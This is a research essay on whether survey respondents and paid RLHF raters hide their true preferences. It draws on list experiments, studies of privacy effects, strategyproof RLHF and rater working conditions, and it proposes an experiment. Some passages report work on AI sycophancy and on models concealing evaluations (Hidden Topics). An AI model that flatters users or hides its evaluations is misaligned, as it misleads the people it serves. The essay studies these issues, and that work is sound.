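The institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, defended asking about the panel on the grounds that a stubborn panellist might call progress rapid whatever happened, and asking what their peers will say at least separates that person's view from the group's. Karger also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed. titotal suggested asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding a question about the panel that organisers can score.

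*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, partly resolved the confusion. It collected probabilities for the three scenarios from economists and other respondents, but the question was still which one a panel of experts would judge the best match. On average, the economists gave the rapid-progress scenario a 14% probability. The organisers paid experts $100 an hour and offered $500 prizes for the best written explanations, so no money depended on whether a forecast was sincere.

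LEAP has also asked about dangers for which no scoring rule can easily reward accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100, when few respondents would be alive to receive a prize.

### Raters who want to steer the model

Research on incentives in RLHF usually addresses a different kind of dishonesty. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that raters care only about how the final model behaves and will misreport their preferences if doing so moves the model in their favour. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting.

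They prove, using simple examples with two raters, that two existing methods can reward a rater for lying. In an everyday version of one example, one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. The developer can build a balanced model, which scores 0.5 on both, or a curt one, which scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the developer builds the balanced model because its total score is higher (1 compared with 0.75). But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their preferences about warmth cancel out and only brevity counts. The developer then builds the curt model, which raises the first rater's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

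A method that removes every incentive for raters to misreport their preferences can leave them much less satisfied on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any such strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic voting result, which says that a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two fixed options. With ten raters, for example, one might decide the outcome even though the other nine want the opposite.

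Their remedy leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of a response, such as warmth, and takes the median across raters. If five raters give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. If the last rater claims a weight of 100 instead, the median stays at 3, but the mean rises from 3 to 22. The method also makes cautious assumptions where the labels leave the weights uncertain. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more labels, and the model approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and labels both grow. This requires the additional assumption, roughly, that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others. The method needs no payments, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider impractical in many cases.

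None of this helps a rater who is afraid of their employer. Such a rater may not care what the model does, and using the median doesn't change what a reviewer at the labelling firm can see or who gets more work. The median also protects against exaggeration by a few people, but fear can make most of a team shift their scores in the same direction. Suppose five raters privately give a joke about religion harm scores of 10, 20, 20, 30 and 40. If the two at 20 and the one at 40 report 80 because they fear an audit, the median rises from 20 to 80, while the mean rises only from 24 to 56.

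Strategyproof training is meant to prevent strategic answers, which aren't falsification in Kuran's sense. A developer who used it could still end up with labels full of falsified preferences.

### How much honesty would have to pay

Even with a perfect scoring rule, the reward for honesty has to outweigh whatever made people lie. If the organisers could somehow check the answer to a question about extinction, and used the earlier $100 Brier payment, a researcher who privately believes 20% but reports 2% would give up an expected $100 × (0.2 − 0.02)², or $3.24. Reporting 10% instead of 20% would reduce the expected payment by $1.

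Now suppose the researcher thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that their answer will leak, and that a leak would cost them $200,000 in future earnings. The expected cost of honesty is $20. To outweigh it, the organisers would have to raise the stake from $100 to more than $617. With 2,800 respondents, they could owe up to $1.7 million for one question, whereas Grace and colleagues paid each respondent $50 for the whole survey.

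Larger payments might also make respondents more nervous, because organisers usually have to link answers to people in order to pay them. The charity donations in the study of psychologists avoided this, but donations are probably a weaker incentive than personal pay. For raters, the labelling firm's reviewers would also still decide who kept their job, and a bonus of a few cents per honest label won't persuade someone to risk a month's wages.

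Privacy is a much cheaper way to change the calculation. If the organisers could convince the researcher that the chance of a leak was one in a million, the expected cost of honesty would fall from $20 to 20 cents, and the original $100 stake would be more than enough.

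## How large misreporting has proved in other fields

Political scientists have measured for decades how much people misreport on subjects such as racism, bribery and dictators. None of these figures comes from raters or AI researchers, but they give some idea of how large a bias is plausible.

### Thirty years of list experiments

Blair and colleagues looked for every list experiment run up to the end of 2017, published or not, and found 487. They analysed the 264 that included a direct question for comparison and whose researchers had expected people to misreport. Ordinary survey questions would probably show less bias than these, because they weren't chosen for being sensitive.

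The table shows the average answer to the direct question minus the list estimate, in percentage points. A negative figure means fewer people admitted something than the list experiments suggest.

| Topic | Expected misreporting | Average gap (95% interval) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Denial | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Voting in an election | False claims | +7 (−1 to 14) | 10 |
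| Racial prejudice | Denial | +4 (−2 to 9) | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Denial | −1 (−7 to 4) | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Denial | −1 (−8 to 6) | 16 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Exaggeration | −2 (−19 to 14) | 5 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Denial | −8 (−16 to 0) | 13 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Exaggeration | +14 (7 to 21) | 21 |
| All topics | Denial | −3.5 (−5 to −2) | 196 |
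| All topics | Exaggeration | +12 (8 to 15) | 68 |

The article's text misstated several of these numbers, and *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects them without changing any conclusion.

The results for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who had expected people to hide it. People may hold the views they report, or the lists may not have made them feel safe enough to admit more prejudice. An average near zero can also result from biases in opposite directions that cancel out. In one American survey from 1994, people seemed to understate racist views on policy by about 10 points and to overstate racist views on matters such as interracial dating by about the same amount.

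The averages are also poor predictors of the bias in any single case. Blair and colleagues estimate that the true bias in reported support for authoritarian regimes could be anywhere from −14 to +42 points in a new setting.

In 98 of the 264 experiments (37%), the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate than the list. Another 107 were large enough to improve on a direct question but not to detect bias reliably, and only 59 (22%) were large enough to do both. Blair and colleagues therefore warn against reading the small average biases they found as proof that people answer honestly. In most areas the evidence rules out an average bias of 10 or 15 points, but a bias of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

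Of the 166 experiments with enough information to check, 160 passed the test for design effects. But researchers whose lists failed may have been less willing to publish or to share their data.

### Support for the leadership in Russia and China

In early 2015, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, asked Russians how many politicians on a list they supported, adding Vladimir Putin to the list for half of them. Comparing the two groups' answers put Putin's support at about 80%, within 10 points of the answers to a direct question. This suggested that most of the support was sincere, even though the largest biases would be expected where honesty is most dangerous.

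The same team repeated the work from 2020 to 2022, with about 1,600 people in each survey, and got a very different result. In March 2021, 63% of Russians said directly that they supported Putin, but the estimate from one list was 40%. The gap ranged from 9 to 23 points across the 2020 and 2021 surveys. Greater fear might seem to explain the change, since the Russian state had become more repressive since 2015.

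But *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) also reports placebo experiments, which replaced Putin with figures Russians have no reason to lie about. Direct support for Fidel Castro was 56% in March 2021, while the list estimate was 34%. The gap for the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was also 22 points. Something about the lists themselves must therefore have lowered the estimates. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation. Respondents tend to undercount items, and the tendency grows with the length of the list.

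Subtracting the placebo gap from the gap for Putin gives a rough correction. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the team used two kinds of list:

| Other items on the list | Gap for Putin | Gap for Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 21 points | 14 points | 7 points |
| Statements about everyday life and knowledge | 29 points | 31 points | −2 points |

Each difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so neither is distinguishable from zero. The correction also assumes that deflation is the same for Putin and Castro, which Frye and colleagues say may not be true. They judge that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. Random answering, which pulls estimates towards 50%, can't be the whole explanation, because the second list lowered the estimate of Castro's support from 54% to 23%.

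These placebo results cast doubt on an even larger estimate from China. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in 2020. When asked directly, 94% of the first group said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership. In list experiments, the figure was between 65% and 70%. Across the questions, people overstated support for the regime by 28.5 points on average, about twice the typical figure for authoritarian countries.

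Carter and colleagues got similar results after removing inattentive respondents, but attentive people might still undercount. The 28.5-point gap is smaller than the 31-point gap for Castro in Russia, so undercounting could account for much of it.

One of their results is harder to explain this way. Among people who said they wouldn't join a protest against the government, only 8% gave fear as the reason when asked directly. In the list experiments, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear would keep them from protesting, and undercounting would have lowered that figure. However, the direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, while the lists tested each reason separately. Someone who both supported and feared the government could truthfully pick "support" when asked directly and count the statement about fear on a list.

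Other studies in China have found less falsification. Carter and colleagues cite one study that found none, though they think its design gave people too little anonymity, and another that found 5 to 14 points in questions about trust in government. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) mentions experiments in which researchers told some Chinese respondents that the Communist Party was connected with the survey. Those respondents didn't give more politically correct answers than the others. Either they weren't afraid, or they already assumed that the Party could see what they wrote.

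### The shy Trump voter

Opinion polls underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2016, and some commentators suggested that his supporters had been too embarrassed to admit their preference. Coppock (2017) tested this idea in *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?* with a survey of 5,290 American adults two months before the election. When asked directly, 32.5% supported Trump. A list experiment, which conceals each respondent's answer, put his support at 29.6%, if anything lower than the direct question did.

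*Errata On Coppock (2017)* estimates the difference at 3.0 points, with a standard error of 3.3. The results are therefore compatible with hidden support of up to about 3.5 points, but not much more.

The theory could still be right, according to Good Authority's *Why the polls missed in 2016*, because more than 20% of people in two October 2016 surveys named neither Trump nor Hillary Clinton as their choice, and some of them may have been hiding a preference for Trump. But a list experiment should count such people, because it estimates support among all respondents, including those who call themselves undecided. If many of them had secretly supported Trump, Coppock's list estimate should have been higher than the direct one.

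A more likely explanation is that Trump's supporters answered polls less often. Boyle, Dayton and colleagues (2023), in *The Shy Respondent and Propensity to Participate in Surveys*, note that 93% of national polls overstated Democratic support in 2020, and that the evidence again doesn't suggest people lied about their vote. Better protecting respondents' privacy won't remove this non-response bias. The bias could also affect AI risk surveys, since most of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited didn't take part.

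### Answering on a computer instead of on paper

People may feel less exposed when they type an answer than when they hand someone a completed form. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, combined 460 results from experiments that compared the two. The 48 samples included about 125,000 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults answering questions about drugs, sex or crime.

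People admitted to more on computers than on paper, with an overall odds ratio of 1.19 (95% interval roughly 1.10 to 1.28). At that ratio, if 10% of people admit to something on paper, about 12% would admit to it on a computer. The effect was larger for more sensitive behaviour, such as using heroin, than for smoking or drinking. It was also much larger when people answered alone than when others were taking the survey nearby. In American samples, after adjusting for changes over time, the odds ratio was 1.61 for people answering alone and 1.18 for those with others nearby.

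Like John and colleagues, Gnambs and Kaspar had to assume that more admissions meant more honesty. The surveys date from 1991 to 2010, and people who now worry about online tracking might find a computer less reassuring. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, a later set of meta-analyses covering personality, mental health and social desirability scales, found a difference close to zero between computer and paper. Computers may help people admit to specific acts without changing how they describe themselves in general.

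Most raters and AI researchers already answer on a computer, so they have had whatever benefit that brings. A firm whose raters work side by side in an office might still reduce misreporting by letting them do sensitive batches alone.

### Students who thought their classmates would see

Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, ran a privacy experiment whose design would suit raters. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements about slavery reparations, gender pronouns, Confederate statues and similar subjects. Braghieri promised one randomly chosen group complete anonymity and hinted to the rest that other students in the study might see their answers and names.

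The second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered acceptable on campus. If the standard deviation was 3 points, the shift was about 0.7 points on the 10-point scale. Moderates and conservatives shifted much more than liberals. As a result, the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public, and anyone who relied on the public answers would have underestimated how much students disagreed.

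Braghieri also asked whether a careful reader could undo the distortion. Suppose every student adds 2 points to their answer in public. A reader who knows this can subtract 2 and recover every private answer. Now suppose half the students add 4 points and the rest add nothing. The average shift is still 2, but the reader can't tell whether a public answer of 8 was an 8 or a 4 in private. Public answers lose information because people differ in how much they care about their image.

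Braghieri measured the loss using mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the students' answers and their personal characteristics and some choices they made with money at stake was 25% to 50% lower for the public answers. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* gives 30% to 50% for the version published in 2024, which added students from the university's San Diego campus.

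In a separate experiment, students saw the public answers and tried to predict the private ones, with a reward for accuracy. They were fairly good at guessing the average shift but bad at guessing who had shifted. Most didn't identify political ideology as the main factor, and they greatly overestimated how well public agreement with a political statement indicated a person's ideology. Correcting a set of ratings or risk estimates by one fixed amount could likewise get the average about right but miss which people had misreported.

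### Academics and climate scientists

Academics are a closer match for AI researchers than voters or students are, but few people have measured the gap between their public and private answers. In a survey of North American academics described in UnHerd, 23% said they would discriminate against a Trump voter applying for a job, while a list experiment put the share at 42%, 19 points higher. Admitting that one would discriminate is probably harder than giving an opinion about AI. Among psychologists, the truth serum raised admissions of questionable research practices by less than 4 points on average.

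In a study published in 2024, Cory Clark and colleagues surveyed 470 psychology professors in the United States about ten taboo conclusions. For every conclusion, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Those who were more confident that a conclusion was true also reported more self-censorship. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones, even though tenure is supposed to protect them. Anyone judging the field by its open discussions would therefore underestimate support for these conclusions.

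The professors' reports of self-censorship don't measure how far their public answers differ from their private ones. The survey does show that academics will state an unpopular belief in a confidential questionnaire even if they keep it out of conversation, which is mildly encouraging for AI risk surveys.

Climate scientists may be biased towards sounding calm. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". They pointed to several changes that had outpaced official projections, and suggested that scientific norms of restraint and dispassion make an alarming estimate feel unprofessional. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report, for instance, left possible rapid changes in ice flow out of its numerical projections of sea-level rise because scientists didn't understand those changes well enough.

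Leaving out what nobody can yet model may simply be sound practice, and a low projection doesn't prove that anyone privately expected a higher one. The pattern is also less clear for temperature. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global warming published since 1970 and found that 10 matched the warming that followed. After they corrected for wrong assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate, 14 matched. Brysse and colleagues suggest a plausible direction for misreporting among AI researchers, who share many of the same norms, but they don't estimate its size.

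### Hiding the use of AI

Some people are reluctant to be open about using AI. In a 2025 study by Yier Ling and Alex Imas, about 60% of university students said they used AI, but students thought that about 90% of their peers did. Researchers often ask about other people to get around embarrassment, because respondents can draw on their own habits without admitting to them. Still, students may overestimate how much their classmates use AI, so the 30-point difference is better read as an upper limit on underreporting.

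The embarrassment has some basis. In four experiments with more than 4,000 participants, also published in 2025, Jessica Reif and colleagues found that people expected to be seen as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and that others did see them that way. Raters who have a chatbot write their explanations also have a strong reason to deny it, because many labelling firms want human judgements. The finding is less relevant to AI researchers, who may worry about sounding alarmist but seldom need to hide that they use the technology.

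### What to expect of raters and AI researchers

If students' opinions follow a bell curve and half of students privately lean towards the approved side, Braghieri's shift of 0.24 standard deviations would raise the share who lean that way in public to about 59%. That 9-point change is close to the average misreporting found for vote selling.

| Setting | Method | Size of misreporting |
|---|---|---|
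| Selling votes | 19 list experiments | Understated by 8 points (4 to 13) |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 list experiments | Overstated by 14 points (7 to 21) |
| Three kinds of prejudice | 42 list experiments | Averages within 4 points of zero |
| Support for Putin, June 2022 | List experiments, minus the gap for Castro | 7 and −2 points, each give or take 13 |
| Support for China's leadership, 2020 | List experiments in two surveys of about 2,000 | Overstated by 28.5 points, possibly inflated by undercounting |
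| Support for Trump, 2016 | List experiment with 5,290 adults | No hidden support found; at most about 3.5 points |
| Drug use, sex and crime | Computer compared with paper, 48 samples | Odds of admitting 19% higher on a computer (10% to 28%) |
| Students' political opinions | Named compared with anonymous answers | 0.24 standard deviations, or about 9 points |
| Academics' bias against Trump voters | List experiment | Understated by 19 points |
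| Students' use of AI | Own use compared with estimates for peers | Understated by up to 30 points |

A reasonable starting estimate for raters is a bias of 5 to 15 percentage points on comparisons where they have a real opinion and think they know which answer the firm wants. If half of them would privately choose a blunt response over a diplomatic one, between 35% and 45% might choose it when they expect a reviewer to disapprove. The bias could be larger at a firm that links every label to a name and readily drops raters, because the threat to their income is more direct than anything Braghieri's students faced. It should be smaller where reviewers rarely check the labels, or where raters lean in different directions because they disagree about what the firm wants.

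On most comparisons the bias should be close to zero, because raters have little reason to misreport, for example, which of two poems they prefer. If one comparison in 20 is sensitive and the bias on those is 10 percentage points, about one label in 200 changes overall. But those changes are all on sensitive subjects and mostly in the same direction.

For AI researchers answering a confidential survey, an average bias of 0 to 5 points is more plausible, and it could run in either direction. They answer online with no interviewer present, and their employers don't see their answers. Prominent researchers publicly defend both high and low risk estimates, so neither is as shameful as selling a vote. Pressure to sound calm in some workplaces and concerned in others would also partly cancel out in the average.

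The bias could reach 10 points or more among employees of an organization with a strong public position, especially if the survey asks for enough personal details to identify them. Interviews and signed statements offer no privacy, so the range of 5 to 15 points suggested for raters is a better guide there. If 40% of researchers in a confidential survey put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, the share who privately think so is probably between 35% and 45%.

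## What is known about misreporting by paid raters

The estimate of 5 to 15 points for raters comes from studies of voters, students and other survey respondents. Researchers and journalists have documented the pressures on raters far better than the effect of those pressures on their answers.

### Guidelines, reviewers and suspensions

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors evaluate ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several replies. Under the written guides, the style of a reply should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". OpenAI also uses this work to make ChatGPT less prone to flatter users and agree with them (sycophancy). A contractor who enjoys a flattering reply can therefore guess that OpenAI wants a low score for it.

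Other contractors review the raters' work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that these reviewers look for signs that a rater has used a chatbot, which can quickly get the rater fired. The reviewers are instructed not to tell raters what made them suspicious. Withholding this makes cheating harder, but honest raters may not know what else could count against them.

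*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 Communications Workers of America survey of 160 American data workers, found that only 14% thought the standards for keeping their job were completely clear and that 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. One former worker complained that the firm presented subjective work as objective. The percentages may not hold for people who compare chatbot replies, because a union that campaigns for data workers helped produce the survey and the respondents included search raters and technical writers.

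Even a small risk of suspension can matter at this level of pay. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and worked a median of 29 paid hours a week, so a four-week suspension would cost a typical worker $1,740. If a rater thinks an honest but unpopular label raises the chance of such a suspension by one in 10,000, giving that label has an expected cost of 17 cents, or about 14% of the pay for a five-minute task.

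Projects differ in how strictly they screen raters. The *PLLuM* (2025) project, which built a family of Polish language models, let annotators start work only if they agreed with expert labels often enough. The criteria included fairness and safety as well as factual correctness, so a candidate with an unusual view of fairness had a reason to copy the experts. For its 2022 work, Anthropic picked its most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025).

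Raters who give the answer the client wants may also believe it, in which case they aren't falsifying anything. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli et al., 2020) describes fieldwork among people who label images for computer vision. Most of these workers saw the labels that clients wanted as correct and self-evident, and assumed that clients and managers knew best. But a rater is likely to have firmer opinions about a political joke than about how to categorise a photograph, and some workers may have told the researchers they agreed because that was the safe answer.

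### Why paying for agreement favours the expected answer

When nobody knows the correct label, a firm can judge raters by how often they agree with each other. In the simplest version, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) calls output agreement, a rater earns money only if their answer matches another randomly chosen rater's.

Suppose a rater privately prefers a blunt reply to a diplomatic one, but thinks each colleague has a 70% chance of choosing the diplomatic one. The firm pays a 10-cent bonus for a match.

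| Whom the rater has to match | Chance of a bonus for "blunt" | Chance of a bonus for "diplomatic" | Expected cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random colleague | 30% | 70% | 4.0 cents |
| The majority of three colleagues | 22% | 78% | 5.7 cents |
| The majority of nine colleagues | 10% | 90% | 8.0 cents |

A bigger panel makes honesty more expensive because its majority is easier to predict.

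Suppose that 60% of the rater's colleagues also privately prefer the blunt reply, but everyone expects the others to choose the diplomatic one. If they all try to earn the bonus, the labels will unanimously favor a reply that only 40% of them prefer. Raters who see these results will be almost certain that their colleagues will choose the diplomatic reply in the next batch, so answering honestly will cost them nearly the full 10 cents. Meanwhile, the firm will see perfect agreement and may conclude that its labels are excellent.

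Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, proved that a firm can't rule out coordinated misreporting by looking at agreement alone. They use "prejudice" for an answer that workers can all coordinate on but that reveals nothing about the correct label. If everyone is honest in one batch and everyone reports the prejudice in another, and both batches have the same pattern of labels, an algorithm given only the labels has to accept both or reject both.

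Della Penna and Reid show that a small number of trusted "gold" labels solves the problem, because workers who report the prejudice will contradict those labels. This works for questions with a correct answer, but on a question of values a gold label is just the developer's opinion, and raters scored against it have a reason to report that opinion instead of their own. The proof also doesn't show how often workers settle on a prejudice, which Della Penna and Reid left to future experiments.

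Some raters will face more pressure to misreport than others. Suppose a firm removes anyone whose agreement with the majority of three colleagues falls below 70%, and a rater disagrees with the expected answer on one comparison in 20. Answering those comparisons honestly lowers the rater's score by about 3 percentage points. That is enough to get a rater at 72% removed, while a rater at 90% would stay well above the cutoff. Falsification may therefore be most common among newcomers still learning the guidelines and people with unusual tastes.

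### Which judgements are most exposed

Raters have the most reason to misreport when they see that their opinion differs from the answer they think is safe. The table lists predictions for several kinds of judgement, but nobody has yet tested these predictions on raters.

| Judgement | Answer that probably seems safe | Predicted distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Prefer the reply that takes no side | Replies that take a side look less popular than they are |
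| Religion | Object to jokes and harsh criticism | Harm overstated |
| Sex | Prefer a refusal or a tamer reply | Explicit replies underrated |
| Offensive language | Mark it as offensive | Offence overstated |
| Dangerous requests | Prefer a refusal | Harm overstated, and refusals overrated |
| Flattery, where the guidelines discourage it | Prefer the franker reply | Liking for flattery understated |
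| Code that runs, or arithmetic | Choose the correct answer | Almost none |

Whether we should expect misreporting to favor flattery depends on the guidelines. If they have no rule against flattery, a rater might think it safer to reward a kind reply to someone's first poem than a harsh one. For code and arithmetic, a reviewer can check the answer, so it is safer for the rater to label honestly.

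Some datasets contain few judgements on sensitive subjects. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of preference labels, filtered out profanity, illegal content, stereotypes and other potentially unsafe material before raters saw the data, so its raters probably had little reason to falsify their preferences. Finding no falsification there would therefore reveal little about ratings on sensitive subjects.

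### Experiments on instructions and purpose

Researchers have shown that instructions can change people's labels without changing what they want. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short stretches of driving in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained a point for each coin and earned 50 points for reaching its goal. In some pairs, one vehicle had scored more points, while the other had made better moves towards the goal.

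The researchers tried to get people to judge by one of these two standards. They showed some participants the relevant scores, trained others to apply a standard, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. Each method shifted reported preferences towards at least one of the standards tested, although the game's points stayed the same. In a follow-up experiment, people who had learned a standard in one game failed to apply it in a new one, possibly because they were tired.

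Guidelines at a labelling firm could have a similar effect, though these participants answered the question as the researchers had explained it and had nothing to fear from answering differently. The experiment shows that labels depend on instructions, but not whether anyone would hide an opinion under pressure.

People also behave differently when they know an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants and the sums were only $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Players who thought they were training an AI insisted more on a fair share,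 even when it cost them money.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the players were trying to instil desirable behaviour in the AI. If so, their choices were strategic, and they would have made the same ones in complete privacy. But they kept insisting on fairness after learning that their decisions no longer trained anything, which someone interested only in teaching the AI would have no reason to do. They may have formed a habit, or the talk of training may have made them want to look fair.

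Neither set of experiments varied who could see a participant's answers or what the participant might lose. No experiments seem to have varied agreement bonuses among people who rate chatbot replies, either. The closest evidence on raters' wish to please is still the hint experiments that de Quidt and colleagues ran with Mechanical Turk workers.

### Raters' attitudes and working conditions

Raters' own views affect their labels to some extent. Sap and colleagues found in earlier research that people's beliefs and identities influenced which language they labelled as toxic. If everyone had reported the expected answer, their beliefs would have made no difference.

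Partial falsification would weaken the link without removing it. Suppose one group of raters privately considers 80% of a set of posts toxic, and another considers 40% toxic. If the second group, to be safe, also labels half of the remaining posts toxic, its figure rises to 70%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 40 points to 10. Researchers could look for this by comparing the gap when a reviewer can see the raters' labels with the gap when nobody can trace them.

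Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material, low pay and heavy workloads might shift raters' preferences towards replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. They present this as a hypothesis, with five predictions and a plan for an audit. They report no measurements and say they have no direct evidence that raters have changed in this way.

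An exhausted rater who prefers the comforting reply wouldn't be falsifying a preference, because the answer is sincere. But the same mathematics applies to both problems. In one illustration, raters produce 20% of labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of reply. The overall preference for such replies then rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 percentage points, and collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this increase.

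Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for people who work in groups of n and whose answers have a correlation of ρ within each group:

effective number of raters = actual number / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among raters, but a shared fear of audits could produce one. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, so a rumour at one contractor could affect many labels.

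The proposed audit examines models instead of raters. It would give each model 200 prompts about subjects such as grief, loneliness and ordinary facts, collect at least five replies to each, and measure how quickly and strongly the replies offer comfort. A planned pilot would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, to test whether the measurements are reliable. Even a clear difference between the versions wouldn't show that strained raters caused it, because the versions also differ in their training data and methods.

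Researchers would need rating histories for a direct test, but companies keep these private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether labels change suddenly when a firm updates its guidelines or a vendor changes its policies. The same records could help reveal falsification. If harm scores for religious jokes jumped in the week a firm began auditing low scores, while ratings of poems stayed the same, fear of the audits would be a plausible explanation.

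### What people want from a chatbot and what they choose

People often say they want AI to be truthful, as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out, but their choices don't always match. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions.

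*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one before choosing which to continue with. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

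Other evidence suggests that there is a limit to how much flattery people want. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) didn't want more sycophancy than an ordinary model already provided, perhaps because companies have adjusted their models to users' tastes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyses three human preference datasets and finds that preferred replies were, on average, somewhat more validating than rejected ones. However, ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

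The gap between stated wishes and actual choices can arise even if nobody falsifies their preferences by claiming to want the truth because it sounds better. Someone can sincerely want an honest assistant and still enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant. They may also believe the praise, and so choose the reply they think is truthful. And if the stated wishes and the choices come from studies of different people, the gap doesn't show that any individual contradicted themselves.

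Choices in an experiment may not be private. A participant who likes flattery might pick an assistant that challenges them to impress the researchers. A better test would compare how many people say they want truthfulness when their answers can be traced and when they can't. If fewer said so when their answers were untraceable, some of those who said it openly were probably trying to look good.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

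As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured falsification in preference labels by randomising privacy or by asking indirectly. The closest is *Hidden Topics* (2026), which uses list experiments to look for evaluations that direct questions might not reveal, but it tests language models rather than the people who rate their replies.

The simplest study would give the same comparisons to four randomly chosen groups of raters. Two groups would know that the requester can see each person's labels, and the other two would know, truthfully, that it can't. Within each pair, one group would earn a bonus for agreeing with the majority. With invented results, the share who choose a blunt reply over a diplomatic one might look like this:

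| | No agreement bonus | Agreement bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Requester can't see each rater's labels | 50% | 43% |
| Requester can see each rater's labels | 42% | 34% |

The top left figure is the best estimate of private preference, because those raters have no audience and gain nothing by agreeing. Visibility alone lowers the figure by 8 points, the bonus alone by 7, and both together by 16. Changing an answer to earn the bonus also counts as falsification, because the bonus is a material consequence of the answer.

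The researchers would need a way to pay the bonus without exposing the labels. An outside organisation could compare the answers and tell the requester only how much each rater had earned. The researchers should also ask a separate group of raters beforehand which reply they think the requester wants, so that nobody can choose the predicted direction after seeing the results. Half of the comparisons could involve code or arithmetic, to check whether raters become careless when nobody can identify them.

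Such a study would be affordable. If 400 raters each label 20 sensitive comparisons, and the share of "safe" answers varies between raters with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a visibility effect of about 5 points. For the same chance of detecting that the bonus makes visibility more harmful, the visibility effect would have to be about 11 points larger with the bonus than without it. If each rater also labels 20 control comparisons, and every comparison takes five minutes, wages at $15 an hour would come to $20,000 before bonuses, a small fraction of a typical labelling contract.

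### Changing how firms collect labels

Without waiting for this study, a firm could protect its raters' answers by accepting labels on sensitive subjects through one-time codes, which prove that a rater finished a batch without revealing which batch was theirs. But the firm could not then remove people who click at random, let a chatbot do the work or sabotage the labels. This is a real danger, since one contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst reply.

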